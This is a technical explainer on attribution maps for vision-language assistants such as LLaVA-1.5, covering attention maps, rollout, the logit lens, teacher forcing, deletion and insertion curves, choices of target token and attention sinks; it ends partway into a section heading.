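# Attributing answers of multimodal language assistants to image regions

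## How an image becomes an answer, and what an attribution map claims

A vision-language assistant is a language model that takes an image and text as input and replies in text. Attribution methods score each region of the image by how much it influenced a chosen word or the whole answer, and usually display the scores as a heat map over the image, called an attribution map. Researchers use these maps to check whether an answer came from the image and to diagnose errors such as naming an object that the image does not contain. Most methods need access to a model's internal states, so most of the evidence comes from models with public weights. LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, is far behind current systems, but its design is simple and much attribution research uses it.

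### From pixels to words

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dog on a sofa and asks what is on the sofa. LLaVA-1.5 answers using an image encoder, a small connecting network called the projector, and a language model.

The encoder is CLIP, a network trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. It accepts images of 336 by 336 pixels, so software first crops and resizes the photograph. The encoder then cuts the image into square patches 14 pixels wide, which gives the 24 by 24 grid (336 / 14 = 24) of 576 patches that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes. CLIP's layers turn each patch into a vector, and in doing so can mix in information from every other patch. The vector at the dog's place in the grid may therefore also carry information about the sofa. Any map that equates a grid position with a place in the picture relies on this mixing being mild.

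The projector converts the encoder's vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In the first LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, it was a single matrix. The follow-up by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the matrix with a two-layer network. Out come 576 visual tokens, each a vector of the same length as a word's. They occupy the place of words without being words: Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, note that a projector's outputs mean nothing readable when decoded through the vocabulary. (Many other models tile large images or merge neighbouring tokens, which makes the way back to pixels harder.)

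The language model, called the decoder, is Vicuna. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) lists 32 layers for its 7-billion-parameter version and 24 for the encoder. The decoder's input is the 576 visual tokens followed by the tokens of the question, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer updates a vector, called the state, at every position. After the last layer, an output head turns the state at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A decoding rule picks a token, the model appends it to the input, and the computation runs again for the next token.

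The probability of an answer is therefore a product. For an image $I$, a question $Q$ and an answer $a$ made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$,

$$p(a \mid I, Q) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(a_t \mid I, Q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

If "A" has probability 0.8 and "dog" has probability 0.9 after "A", the answer "A dog" has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with one term per token. An attribution method needs a number of this kind to explain, called its target, which can be one token's log-probability or the sum for a whole answer.

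### Attention, the logit lens and teacher forcing

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. At each position an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position it may draw on. Softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the value vectors of those positions in proportion to the weights. In matrix form, as Neo and colleagues write it,

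$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V,$$

where $Q$ now stands for the queries, $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, and $M$ is the causal mask, which sets the weight on every later position to zero. Each layer runs many heads in parallel, so one generated word comes with a separate set of weights over the 576 visual tokens for every head in every layer. No single set tells the story. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B made no significant difference to the output logit on most of the sampled images, which suggests that the flow from image to text runs through many heads at once.

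Because the image comes before the question, the causal mask prevents the visual tokens from taking in anything from the question at any layer. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the states of these tokens hold only what the image supplies. The dog's visual tokens go through exactly the same states whether the question is about the sofa or the wallpaper.

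The logit lens is a way to read such states by applying the output head, which normally follows the last layer, to a state from an earlier layer and listing the highest-scoring words. *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this method on LLaVA-1.5 to follow the next word's probability from layer to layer. Applied to a visual token, the lens gives the highest-scoring words for that patch's state. Neo and colleagues found fragments such as "swe" and "diam" at patches showing a sweater with a diamond pattern.

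Teacher forcing helps test whether an image region mattered to an answer. Changing the region and comparing the answers is difficult because the model may write a completely different sentence. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) show LLaVA-1.5 a painting and ask who made it. The model names Leonardo da Vinci, but when the image is fully blurred, it names Vincent van Gogh. The two sentences have no common word-by-word score, so Xing and colleagues keep the original answer fixed, feed it in after the question, and record the probability of each of its tokens given the blurred image and the words before it. One pass through the model is enough because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

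### Why a classifier's heat map does not carry over

Heat maps for neural networks were first developed for image classifiers, which take an image and return one score per class. For a classifier, the score to explain is obvious (the one for "dog", say), and the image is the only possible source of evidence. An assistant has no obvious score to explain, and its answers can draw on evidence other than the image.

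A language assistant outputs many words, and most of them are not about the picture. In the da Vinci answer, Xing and colleagues found that the probabilities of words like "was" and "by" hardly changed when they blurred the image. A map for the whole sentence has to combine these words with the few that did depend on the image.

Each output also depends on the words already written. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, give the example of a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork. A classifier-style map for "fork" highlights the plate too. To check whether this is general, they paired maps at random and compared the distance between them with how closely related their words were. Related words tended to have similar maps, but the correlation between relatedness and distance was weak, −0.16 over random pairs and −0.36 when each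 word was paired with its closest relative. Some of that overlap may be legitimate, since forks lie next to plates.

Li and colleagues conclude from this dependence that masking the image and observing the output is an invalid test for assistants, because the text changes with every mask. This objection holds when the model writes a new answer for each mask, but it is much less convincing against teacher forcing, which keeps the text fixed. Teacher forcing has a different problem, because the earlier words remain and still provide evidence for later ones. Once "Leon" is in the text, the remaining fragments of "Leonardo da Vinci" stay likely however blurred the painting is, so a low image score for "Vinci" is accurate for that fragment but misleading about the whole name.

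A model can also draw its answer from the text instead of the image. In *LVLM-Interpret*, Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-1.5 two differently worded questions about the same garbage truck. It answered yes to both, saying first that the door was open and then that it was closed. Asked the colour of a man's shirt, the same model answered consistently across wordings, and changed its answer when they recoloured the shirt in the image. These are two selected examples, so they don't show how often either behaviour occurs. Xing and colleagues measured how far an answer's probability falls when the image is fully blurred. On MMVP, a set of questions about images that CLIP confuses, 25.3% of LLaVA-1.5's answers lost less than 30% of their probability. On MMStar, whose questions human reviewers had selected for needing the image, 7.5% did. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) cites recent evidence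 that a model's language prior, its tendency to produce a word from the text alone, helps with high-level reasoning but often misleads on questions of plain perception.

A heat map shows each region's share of the image's influence on a word, but not how large that influence is. Most methods rescale their scores to fill the colour range, so a word that barely depends on the image can get as vivid a map as one that depends on it entirely.

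### Four claims that look alike

The same bright patch over the dog can support four different statements. *AnswerMap* (2026), which also proposes its own map, sorts existing methods by what each cell's score measures, and its categories closely match these four statements.

One possible claim is that the model read this region, meaning that attention carried information from the region's visual tokens while the model was producing the word. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *SATORI-R1*, compute the common version of this map, which averages the attention weights from answer tokens to visual tokens over all layers and heads and reshapes the result into the image grid. An attention weight measures how much of a position's value vector was mixed into the output, but not what that vector contained or whether later layers used it. Attention can therefore miss regions that affect the answer.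 In *AnswerMap*'s tests on Qwen3-VL-4B, greying out the eighth of the image with the highest attention changed 18.8% of correct answers to questions about text in pictures, compared with 8.2% for a random eighth and 53.4% for the eighth chosen using *AnswerMap*'s own scores.

Logit-lens maps and activation maps are used to make a different claim, that a region's state favours the word. Activation maps take the product of each visual token's final state with the output head's weights for the word. Because the question cannot reach the visual tokens, this claim concerns what the model has encoded at that spot, and the answer often does not draw on it. For example, the patches of a red traffic light could favour "red" even though the model answers "green". Veikherman and colleagues trained a small classifier on logit-lens rankings to detect whether an object and its correct colour, material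 or shape were present in the states of the visual tokens. They estimated that the right evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of the errors of LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Allowing for an imperfect classifier lowers the figures to at least 77.5% and 61.0%. The study covers simple attributes only, and the method requires the object's location.

The claim that the word needs this region is about the effect of taking the region away. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, score it for a single token as

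$$1 - p(a_t \mid V \setminus S,\, Q,\, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

where $V$ is the full set of image regions and $V \setminus S$ is what remains without the region $S$. Neo and colleagues did the removal among the visual tokens, overwriting those at an object's position and their immediate neighbours with an average token. Replacing about 33 tokens in this way made LLaVA-1.5 drop the object from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it, while replacing 40 random tokens did so in 2%. They had, however, kept only images in which covering the object with noise already made the model miss it. The experiment is good evidence that the information sits at the object's own tokens. It cannot tell how often a model needs the object's pixels in the first place, because the selection guaranteed that it did.

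Last, a map can mean that a region alone is sufficient for the answer. Chen and colleagues measure this with $p(a_t \mid S, Q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$, the token's probability when the model receives only $S$. A region can be sufficient without being necessary when the image contains redundant evidence. If there are two dogs on the sofa, either one is enough for "dog", so neither is necessary, and a method that removes one region at a time may find no important region. A region can also be necessary without being sufficient, as when the question is whether the dog is bigger than the cat and the model needs to see both animals.

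Chen and colleagues add the scores for sufficiency and need together, and the sum can hide the difference between them. If "dog" has probability 0.9 whenever at least one dog is visible, the left-hand dog scores 0.9 for sufficiency and 0.1 for need. A region that is necessary but useless by itself might score 0.1 for sufficiency and 0.9 for need, which gives the same total of 1.0.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and two curves

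A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it matches where a person would expect the evidence to be. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws this distinction for text models and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will believe it. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give the opposite example, a photograph of a car on a road. If a classifier labels the photograph "car" partly because of the road, an accurate map highlights the road and so scores lower when compared with a human-drawn box around the car. Overlap with human boxes or outlines therefore measures plausibility, however precise the outlines are. Whether a map is faithful also depends on what it is taken to claim. If there are two dogs on the sofa, a map that highlights the left one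 is right as a claim about what is enough for the answer, but wrong as a claim about what the answer needs.

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two measurements that require no human input. A deletion curve plots the target against the fraction of pixels removed from the image, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. With a good map the target falls early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts from an emptied image, typically a heavily blurred one, and plots the target as pixels are restored in the same order, so a larger area is better.

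We can remove the photograph with one dog a quarter at a time and record the probability of "dog" at each step. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Share of image removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| In a random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Joining the points with straight lines makes each area a sum of four strips, in which the two end values count half. For the map's order that is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.30, and for the random order 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.05) = 0.55. Deleting pixels in the map's order therefore removed the evidence faster than deleting them at random. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 for an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before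 the classifier stops recognizing the bird. That is exact only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. In the dog example, the probability is already down to 0.4 after a quarter of the image has been deleted in the map's order.

The deletion and insertion curves test which image regions are necessary and which are sufficient for the target, the quantity on the vertical axis. For an assistant, the target is usually the probability of a fixed answer under teacher forcing, and the area under the curve depends considerably on how the target is defined. Chen and colleagues report a deletion area of 0.75 for their method with LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP when the target averages over every token of the answer, and 0.50 when it covers only the tokens most sensitive to the image.

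## Choosing which words of the answer to explain

An attribution map explains one number, so a different number gives a different map. For the caption "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green bananas and leaves", Chen and colleagues draw separate maps for the whole sentence, for "cat" and for "bananas", using the same photograph and answer. A reader who doesn't know which words a map explains can't tell whether a bright patch on the tree is evidence for "bananas", "perched" or the whole sentence.

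### From a word fragment to a whole answer

The smallest target is a single token, which may be only part of a word. The later fragments of a name such as "Leonardo da Vinci" barely depend on the image, so a map for "inci" alone would be nearly meaningless. Adding up the log-probabilities of all the fragments avoids this problem, because the first fragment then accounts for most of the change in the total.

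Another option is to make one map per fragment and combine the maps afterwards. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) do this in *WISH*, with a method that explains single words. When they compare a word's map with the outline of the object it names, they follow a convention from Li and colleagues and count only the fragment map that fits the outline best. These overlap scores are somewhat inflated for words with several fragments, because someone with a new photograph has no outline to choose by. When they test maps for whole captions, they scale every token's map to the same total before adding them, which gives "with" as much weight as "frisbee".

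For a set of words, Chen and colleagues use the sum of the words' probabilities as the target, while Xing and colleagues use the sum of their log-probabilities. Suppose that covering a region cuts one token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 and another's from 0.05 to 0.005. The first token loses more probability (0.3 against 0.045), but the second loses more log-probability (2.30 against 0.41, in natural logarithms). A map built on log-probabilities therefore gives more weight to unlikely words whose probability the image raises by a small absolute amount.

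### Log-probability or raw logit

Some methods explain the token's logit instead of its log-probability. The two are related by

$$\log p(a_t) = z_t - \log \sum_{w} e^{z_w},$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of the chosen token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The logit measures support for the word by itself, while the log-probability measures support for it over the alternatives.

A model choosing between "dog", with a logit of 8, and "cat", with a logit of 7, gives "dog" a probability of 0.73. If covering a region lowers both logits by 2, a logit map marks the region as important, but a log-probability map leaves it blank because the probability of "dog" is still 0.73. The opposite can happen with a region that counts against "cat", such as a long muzzle. If covering the muzzle raises the logit of "cat" from 5 to 7 and leaves the logit of "dog" at 8, the probability of "dog" falls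 from 0.95 to 0.73, and only the log-probability map shows the muzzle.

Researchers use both logits and log-probabilities as targets, sometimes in the same work. Wahba and colleagues use a logit to decide which parts of the model to build a map from, then test the finished map on log-probabilities. The target can also be a word the model did not write. When a model wrongly answers "Yes" to a question about an object, Chen and colleagues explain the first-token probability of "No" to find the regions that would support the right answer.

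### What fixing the earlier words leaves out

Researchers usually compute all these targets with teacher forcing, which keeps the earlier words of the answer fixed, so the model can still use them to predict later ones. In the caption "A man throws a frisbee", the word "throws" keeps "frisbee" fairly likely even after a researcher blurs the photograph, although the model chose "throws" because of the photograph. A map for "frisbee" therefore shows the image's direct influence on that word but not its influence through "throws".

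The log-probability of the whole answer includes both, because it adds up the terms for every word, but it applies to only one exact wording. If covering part of the photograph would lead the model to write "Someone is playing frisbee", the probability of the original caption drops sharply even though the model still detects a frisbee. To find out whether the model would still mention the object, a researcher has to have it generate a new answer. Chen and colleagues do this for wrong yes-or-no answers by removing regions and checking whether the model's new answer is correct.

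### Keeping the words that depend on the image

To pick out the words that depend on the picture, Xing and colleagues score every token twice, once with the original image $I$ and once with a fully blurred copy $\tilde{I}$. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log p(a_t \mid I, Q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}) - \log p(a_t \mid \tilde{I}, Q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

They drop the first token and keep each later token whose score exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. The target is the sum of the kept tokens' log-probabilities. Here is the calculation for an invented caption, with invented numbers and a threshold of 1.

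| Token | Log-probability with the image | Without it | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | −1.8 | 1.5 | No (first token) |
| man | −0.5 | −2.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
| with | −0.1 | −0.15 | 0.05 | No |
| a | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | No |
| frisbee | −0.2 | −4.2 | 4.0 | Yes |

A score of 4.0 means that the image makes "frisbee" about 55 times as likely, since $e^{4} \approx 55$. The factor for "with" is only 1.05. The five scores add up to 7.65, the log-likelihood ratio of the whole caption. The target is −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7, and the map shows which regions keep this value high.

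The first token can score high for reasons unrelated to what the picture shows, because it often determines the structure of the rest of the sentence. When asked who made the da Vinci painting, LLaVA-1.5 began its answer with "Yes" when the image was clear and with "The" when it was blurred. A map for that token would partly explain a choice of phrasing. Leaving out the first token is sensible for full sentences, but it makes the rule unusable for one-word answers such as "Yes", which have no other token to explain.

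Xing and colleagues tested the rule on LLaVA-1.5 against using the whole answer as the target and against using keywords picked by standard text software. The table gives the areas under the deletion and insertion curves. CV-Bench, like MMVP and MMStar, is a set of questions about images.

| Test | Tokens above the threshold | Whole answer | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP, deletion (lower is better) | 0.366 | 0.403 | 0.367 |
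| MMStar, deletion | 0.292 | 0.286 | 0.302 |
| CV-Bench, deletion | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.402 |
| MMVP, insertion (higher is better) | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.809 |
| MMStar, insertion | 0.953 | 0.906 | 0.931 |
| CV-Bench, insertion | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.899 |

The rule does best overall, but by small margins. On MMVP, the keyword software did almost exactly as well without using the image. One likely reason for the small margins is that a token whose probability never changes adds only a constant to the target, which doesn't affect the map. Irrelevant words make the map worse only if many of them shift slightly in probability with each change to the image, or if they react strongly because of phrasing, as first tokens do.

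These results also come from favourable cases, because Xing and colleagues first discarded questions that any of their models could answer without much help from the image. This left 35% of MMVP, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench. They acknowledge that their method may fail when the original and blurred images give similar scores.

### When the probability rises and then falls

Chen and colleagues use a related rule to evaluate maps. They call a token sensitive if its score changes by more than 0.2 when the whole image is masked. They describe this as a change in logits, but their formulas use probabilities. In the invented caption, "frisbee" is sensitive because its probability falls from 0.82 to 0.015, while "with" is not because its probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.86. A fixed difference can miss unlikely words that a ratio would catch. A word that falls from 0.15 to 0.01 misses the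 cut-off because the change is only 0.14, although the image makes the word 15 times as likely.

The choice of words affects the measured gap between methods. Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE, their method of searching over image regions, on captions by LLaVA-1.5. When they scored every token, EAGLE had an insertion area of 0.597, against 0.530 for the best competitor. When they scored only the sensitive tokens, the figures were 0.534 and 0.412, so the lead nearly doubled.

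They nevertheless object to judging a word's dependence on the image by comparing only the full image with no image. As a method adds regions one by one, the word's probability can rise and then fall, so the two end points may be close even when the image strongly affects the word. For example, a photograph might show a frisbee near a white dinner plate. With no image, "frisbee" has a probability of 0.40. As the method adds four regions in turn, the probability becomes 0.80, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.45, falling when the plate comes into view. The log-likelihood ratio between the full image and no image is only 0.12, so most thresholds would drop the word.

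Their alternative is to add up how far the probability lies above its lowest point at every step:

$$I_t = \sum_{r=1}^{N} \Big( p_t(r) - \min_{1 \le j \le N} p_t(j) \Big),$$

where $p_t(r)$ is the token's probability when the first $r$ of $N$ regions are visible. In the example this gives 0.35 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.90, while a word whose probability never moves gets 0.

The objection is sound, but the formula starts from one visible region and omits the case where none are visible. If the first region alone raises a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.9 and it stays there, the word scores 0, the same as a word that doesn't depend on the image. The algorithm in the paper's supplement instead measures the distance below the highest point, so two implementations could identify different words as dependent on the image. The score also takes a lot of computation because it requires ranking the regions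 by importance. Wahba and colleagues counted more than 4,000 model runs per word for EAGLE's search, whereas the log-likelihood ratio takes two runs for the entire answer.

### Weights in place of a cut-off

A threshold treats a word just above it as fully relevant and a word just below it as irrelevant. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, avoids this by making a map for every token from attention weights and gradients, then averaging the maps with unequal weights. The weight of token $t$ is

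$$\beta_t = \frac{p_t\, a_t}{\sum_k p_k\, a_k},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave the token and $a_t$ is the average relevance of the question's words to it. A word counts for more if the model was confident in it and if it is closely connected to the question. Unlike the log-likelihood ratio, this weight does not involve a comparison with a blurred image, so it doesn't measure whether the word depended on the picture.

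Shen tested the weights on Qwen2.5-VL-32B by comparing its maps with maps of where people looked when answering the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.250 with both factors, 0.203 without the connection to the question, 0.185 without confidence and 0.182 without either. These correlations are evidence only that the maps are plausible.

The confidence factor can also reduce the weight of errors. In one of Shen's examples, the model describes several dishes and mentions noodles that aren't in the image. It gave "noodles" a low probability, so the word contributes little to the combined map. An invented word with a high probability would keep its weight. The low weight helps a reader who wants to see the evidence for the correct part of the answer, but a reader looking for the source of the error needs the map for "noodles" alone.

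### Do function words have a place in the image?

Function words such as "a", "the" and "and" play a grammatical role and don't name anything visible. Shen leaves them in the combined map because they often produce clean and meaningful maps themselves. Li and colleagues instead treat a bright map for a function word as an error. Their method, Token Activation Map, subtracts the part of a word's map that appears to come from earlier words, and their evaluation gives higher scores when function-word maps are dark.

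Li and colleagues find the brightness that separates object from background in each noun's map, average it over the nouns in the answer, and apply that level to the function words. A function word's score, Func-IoU, is the share of its map below the level, so a blank map gets 100%. They combine this with Obj-IoU, the overlap between a noun's map and the outline of the object:

$$\text{F1-IoU} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Obj-IoU} \cdot \text{Func-IoU}}{\text{Obj-IoU} + \text{Func-IoU}}.$$

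The penalty affects the result considerably. For captions by Qwen2-VL-7B, Li and colleagues report that an ordinary activation map gets an Obj-IoU of 22.5% and a Func-IoU of 42.4%, for a combined score of 29.4%. Token Activation Map gets 28.1% and 71.9%, for a combined score of 40.4%. If its function-word maps had been as bright as the ordinary ones, its combined score would have been 33.8%.

Li and colleagues exclude prepositions and numbers from the penalty on function words, since these words can refer to location and quantity. The score therefore doesn't penalize a bright map for "with", although Li and colleagues describe such activity as redundant when discussing an example.

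Wahba and colleagues question the assumption behind the penalty. In a caption saying that a woman in a green vest "leads a horse", their map for the "a" before "horse" already highlights the horse. They use the term look-ahead grounding for cases where a model, while producing a function word, already uses the image region of the object it is about to name. They tested for it with 2,984 nouns in captions that six models generated for photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection in which objects are outlined. Each caption introduced at least two objects, and each function word came before the first mention of its object.

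Their first metric, Function-Word Perturbation, measures whether the region marked for a function word matters to the noun that follows. For "a horse", they replace the brightest cells in the map for "a" with a uniform colour and record how far the log-probability of "horse" falls. They repeat this with the maps for the caption's other function words. The score is the first fall minus the average of the others, so a method that produces the same map for every word scores zero. The final score is averaged over different amounts of replaced image.

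WISH scored 0.52, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.62. Hiding the region marked for a noun's own function word cut the noun's probability by a further factor of about 1.7 compared with hiding the regions marked for other function words. The average score was positive for all seven methods compared, including 0.16 for Token Activation Map, so the effect does not depend on how WISH builds its maps.

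The second metric, Function-Word Segmentation, is the overlap between the function word's map and the outline of the upcoming object, minus the average overlap with the other objects introduced in the caption. WISH scored 2.68 percentage points, and the next best method scored 1.22. The preference for the upcoming object is consistent but slight. By comparison, WISH's maps for the nouns themselves overlap their objects by about 22% on the same measure.

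The evidence is weaker on whether the model needs the region to write the function word itself. Hiding the marked region lowered the function word's log-probability, and by more for WISH than for any other method. But Wahba and colleagues did not subtract the effect of hiding other regions for this measurement, so some of the drop may come from hiding any part of the image. Many captions also open with a function word, and the image affects the first token partly because the model is choosing how to begin.

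The dispute is narrower than it appears, because Wahba and colleagues average over four kinds of function word (articles and similar determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and numerals), while Li and colleagues' penalty exempts prepositions and numerals. Unsurprisingly, the "three" in "three children" depends on the image regions where the children are. The averages therefore don't show how strong the effect is for "a" and "and", which the penalty covers.

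Even so, the results are a good reason not to read Func-IoU as a measure of faithfulness. A blank map for "a" gets a full score whether or not the model was using the horse, while an accurate map that shows the horse scores lower. Li and colleagues present their combined score as a measure of plausibility, and it is coherent as one. Their concern about activity left over from earlier words also stands, since a map for "a" that highlights the woman instead of the horse would still be suspect. A fairer penalty would count only brightness away from the object about to be named. Token Activation Map itself might benefit from that change, because on one of the six models, LLaVA-OneVision-2, its function-word maps favoured the coming object more than WISH's did (3.08 points against 2.45).

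## Turning attention over image tokens into a map

An attention map requires almost no extra computation, because the model computes the attention weights anyway. Recording them takes one run of the model, without gradients or altered images.

### The basic recipe

Suppose LLaVA-1.5 has written "A" and is about to write "dog". The state that predicts "dog" is at the last position filled so far, the one holding "A". In each head, this position has a row of weights that covers the system instruction (which usually opens the prompt), the 576 visual tokens, the question and the answer so far. The recipe keeps the visual columns of the row, averages them over all heads and layers, and arranges the averages in the 24 by 24 grid:

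$$A_t(j) = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{\ell,h}_{t,j},$$

where $\alpha^{\ell,h}_{t,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives visual token $j$ while the model predicts token $t$. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the map for one word averages 1,024 rows. Taking the row at "dog" itself is an easy mistake, and it gives the map for the word after "dog".

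Wahba and colleagues included raw attention as a baseline when they tested WISH, and found it weak on some tasks but respectable on others. For nouns in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions of PASCAL VOC photographs, raw attention's maps overlapped the object's outline by 14.2%, compared with 21.8% for Token Activation Map and 30.0% for WISH. The researchers also used a deletion score, which grows as the target's log-probability falls. For class names on ImageNet photographs, raw attention scored 0.18 and WISH 1.03. For answers to questions from VQAv2, raw attention scored 0.80, below WISH at 0.92 but above Token Activation Map at 0.67.

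### Rollout

The recipe captures only direct transfers from the image to the predicting position. Information about the dog may first move to a word of the question and reach the predicting position from there several layers later. The second step appears as attention to text, so the map doesn't include it.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, follows these indirect paths by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. It first averages the heads within each layer to get a matrix $\bar{A}^{\ell}$. It then mixes in the identity matrix $I$, because each layer adds its output to the state it received, so every position keeps much of its own content:

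$$\hat{A}^{\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{\ell} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{L}\,\hat{A}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}.$$

The map is the predicting position's row of $R$, cut down to the visual columns.

As an example, a model might have two layers and three positions: a visual token, a question word and the last position. In layer 1, the attention weight on the visual token is 0.6 from the question word and 0 from the last position. In layer 2, the last position's weights are 0.1 on the visual token, 0.7 on the question word and 0.2 on itself. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which halves the weights between different positions. The question word's layer 1 weight on the visual token becomes 0.3, and the last position's layer 2 weights become 0.05 on the visual token and 0.35 on the question word. The visual token's rollout score is then 0.05 + 0.35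 × 0.3 = 0.155, about two thirds of which comes through the question word. Averaging the last position's original weights on the visual token over the two layers gives 0.05.

Rollout treats each attention weight as the amount of content transferred, regardless of what the value vector contained, and its equal split between attention and identity is only a convention. In a language model, the causal mask adds another distortion. Each multiplication either keeps weight in place or moves it to an earlier position, so over dozens of layers the weight drifts toward the start of the sequence. Since visual tokens usually follow reading order, this drift favours the top of the image.

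Tests of rollout disagree. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares eight methods on visual reasoning questions. On VisualPuzzles, rollout had the largest insertion area, 0.622. On MMStar, its insertion area of 0.681 was close to the best score of 0.726, but its deletion area of 0.370 was the second worst. In *AnswerMap*'s tests on Qwen3-VL-4B, rollout did about as well as a random map. Indirect paths plausibly matter more for solving a multi-step puzzle than for finding a named object.

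### Why the plain average looks poor

Averaging attention over all heads and layers gives readable maps in some image classifiers and image generators. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same average is sparse and noisy in LLaVA-1.5.

Part of the reason is that attention differs between layers. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that it shifts from text to image across the layers, and that deep layers focus sparsely on the regions holding the evidence, often even when the answer is wrong. Averaging over every layer dilutes this signal. *VisionQ* (2026) averages the heads of selected layers only, and tests the result on questions for which annotators had marked the relevant region. The AUROC was 0.84, meaning that a token inside the region outranked one outside it 84% of the time, compared with 50% by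 chance. Selecting layers does not always work. *AnswerMap* found that attention in even the best layer of Qwen3-VL-4B scored at or below chance.

Another cause is a small number of visual tokens that receive heavy attention regardless of the word. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that the same irrelevant patches received heavy attention in LLaVA-1.5's maps for "knife" and for "cup". Because the patches did not change with the word, the researchers examined the states of the visual tokens. They found that the irrelevant tokens, unlike the relevant ones, had enormous values in a few fixed dimensions.

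The same dimensions are enormous in the marker that opens a text. Language models give this marker a great deal of attention although it has almost no meaning, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the dimensions are numbers 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096, and the model inherited them from LLaMA-2, the language model from which its decoder descends. Kang and colleagues measure how strongly a state $x$ with $D$ dimensions shows this pattern by

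$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x[k]^2}},$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of sink dimensions. They classify a visual token as a sink when $\phi$ is at least 20. At that threshold, a single dimension accounts for 400/4,096, or about 10%, of the state's squared length, while an equal share would be 0.02%. Among visual tokens with high attention weights, the values fell into two clearly separate groups, so the exact threshold matters little.

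To test whether the model uses these tokens, they blocked the text's attention to the visual sinks. This barely changed LLaVA-1.5's performance, while blocking the same number of random visual tokens lowered it considerably. They also measured the length of the vector that each visual token adds to the text position, $\lVert \alpha_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV} \rVert$, where the matrix $W_{OV}$ converts the token's state into the head's output. Sinks contributed much less than other visual tokens despite their high weights. For example, if a sink had weight 0.30 and a converted vector of length 0.1, and a dog patch had weight 0.05 and a vector of length 2, the attention map would show the sink six times as bright as the dog, even though the sink adds only 0.03 and the dog patch adds 0.10.

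A common explanation for sinks is that softmax forces each head's weights to sum to one. When no token is useful to a head, the weight must still go somewhere, and putting it on a token with a tiny value vector barely changes the head's output. An experiment by Kang and colleagues fits this explanation. They moved 60% of the weight on all sinks, including those in the text, to the remaining visual tokens. When they did this in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer answer and scored zero on three benchmarks. When they did it only in heads that already focused on image content, accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, rose from 84.8% to 85.9%. This suggests that in many heads, the weight on sinks keeps out unwanted content while adding little of its own.

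Most visual sinks lie in the background, but *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* finds that a few background tokens do contribute to the answer when a model names the main object. Checking the sink dimensions is therefore a safer way to tell whether a bright background patch is a sink than judging by location, although it requires knowing these dimensions for the language model in question.

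### Subtracting the average map of the answer

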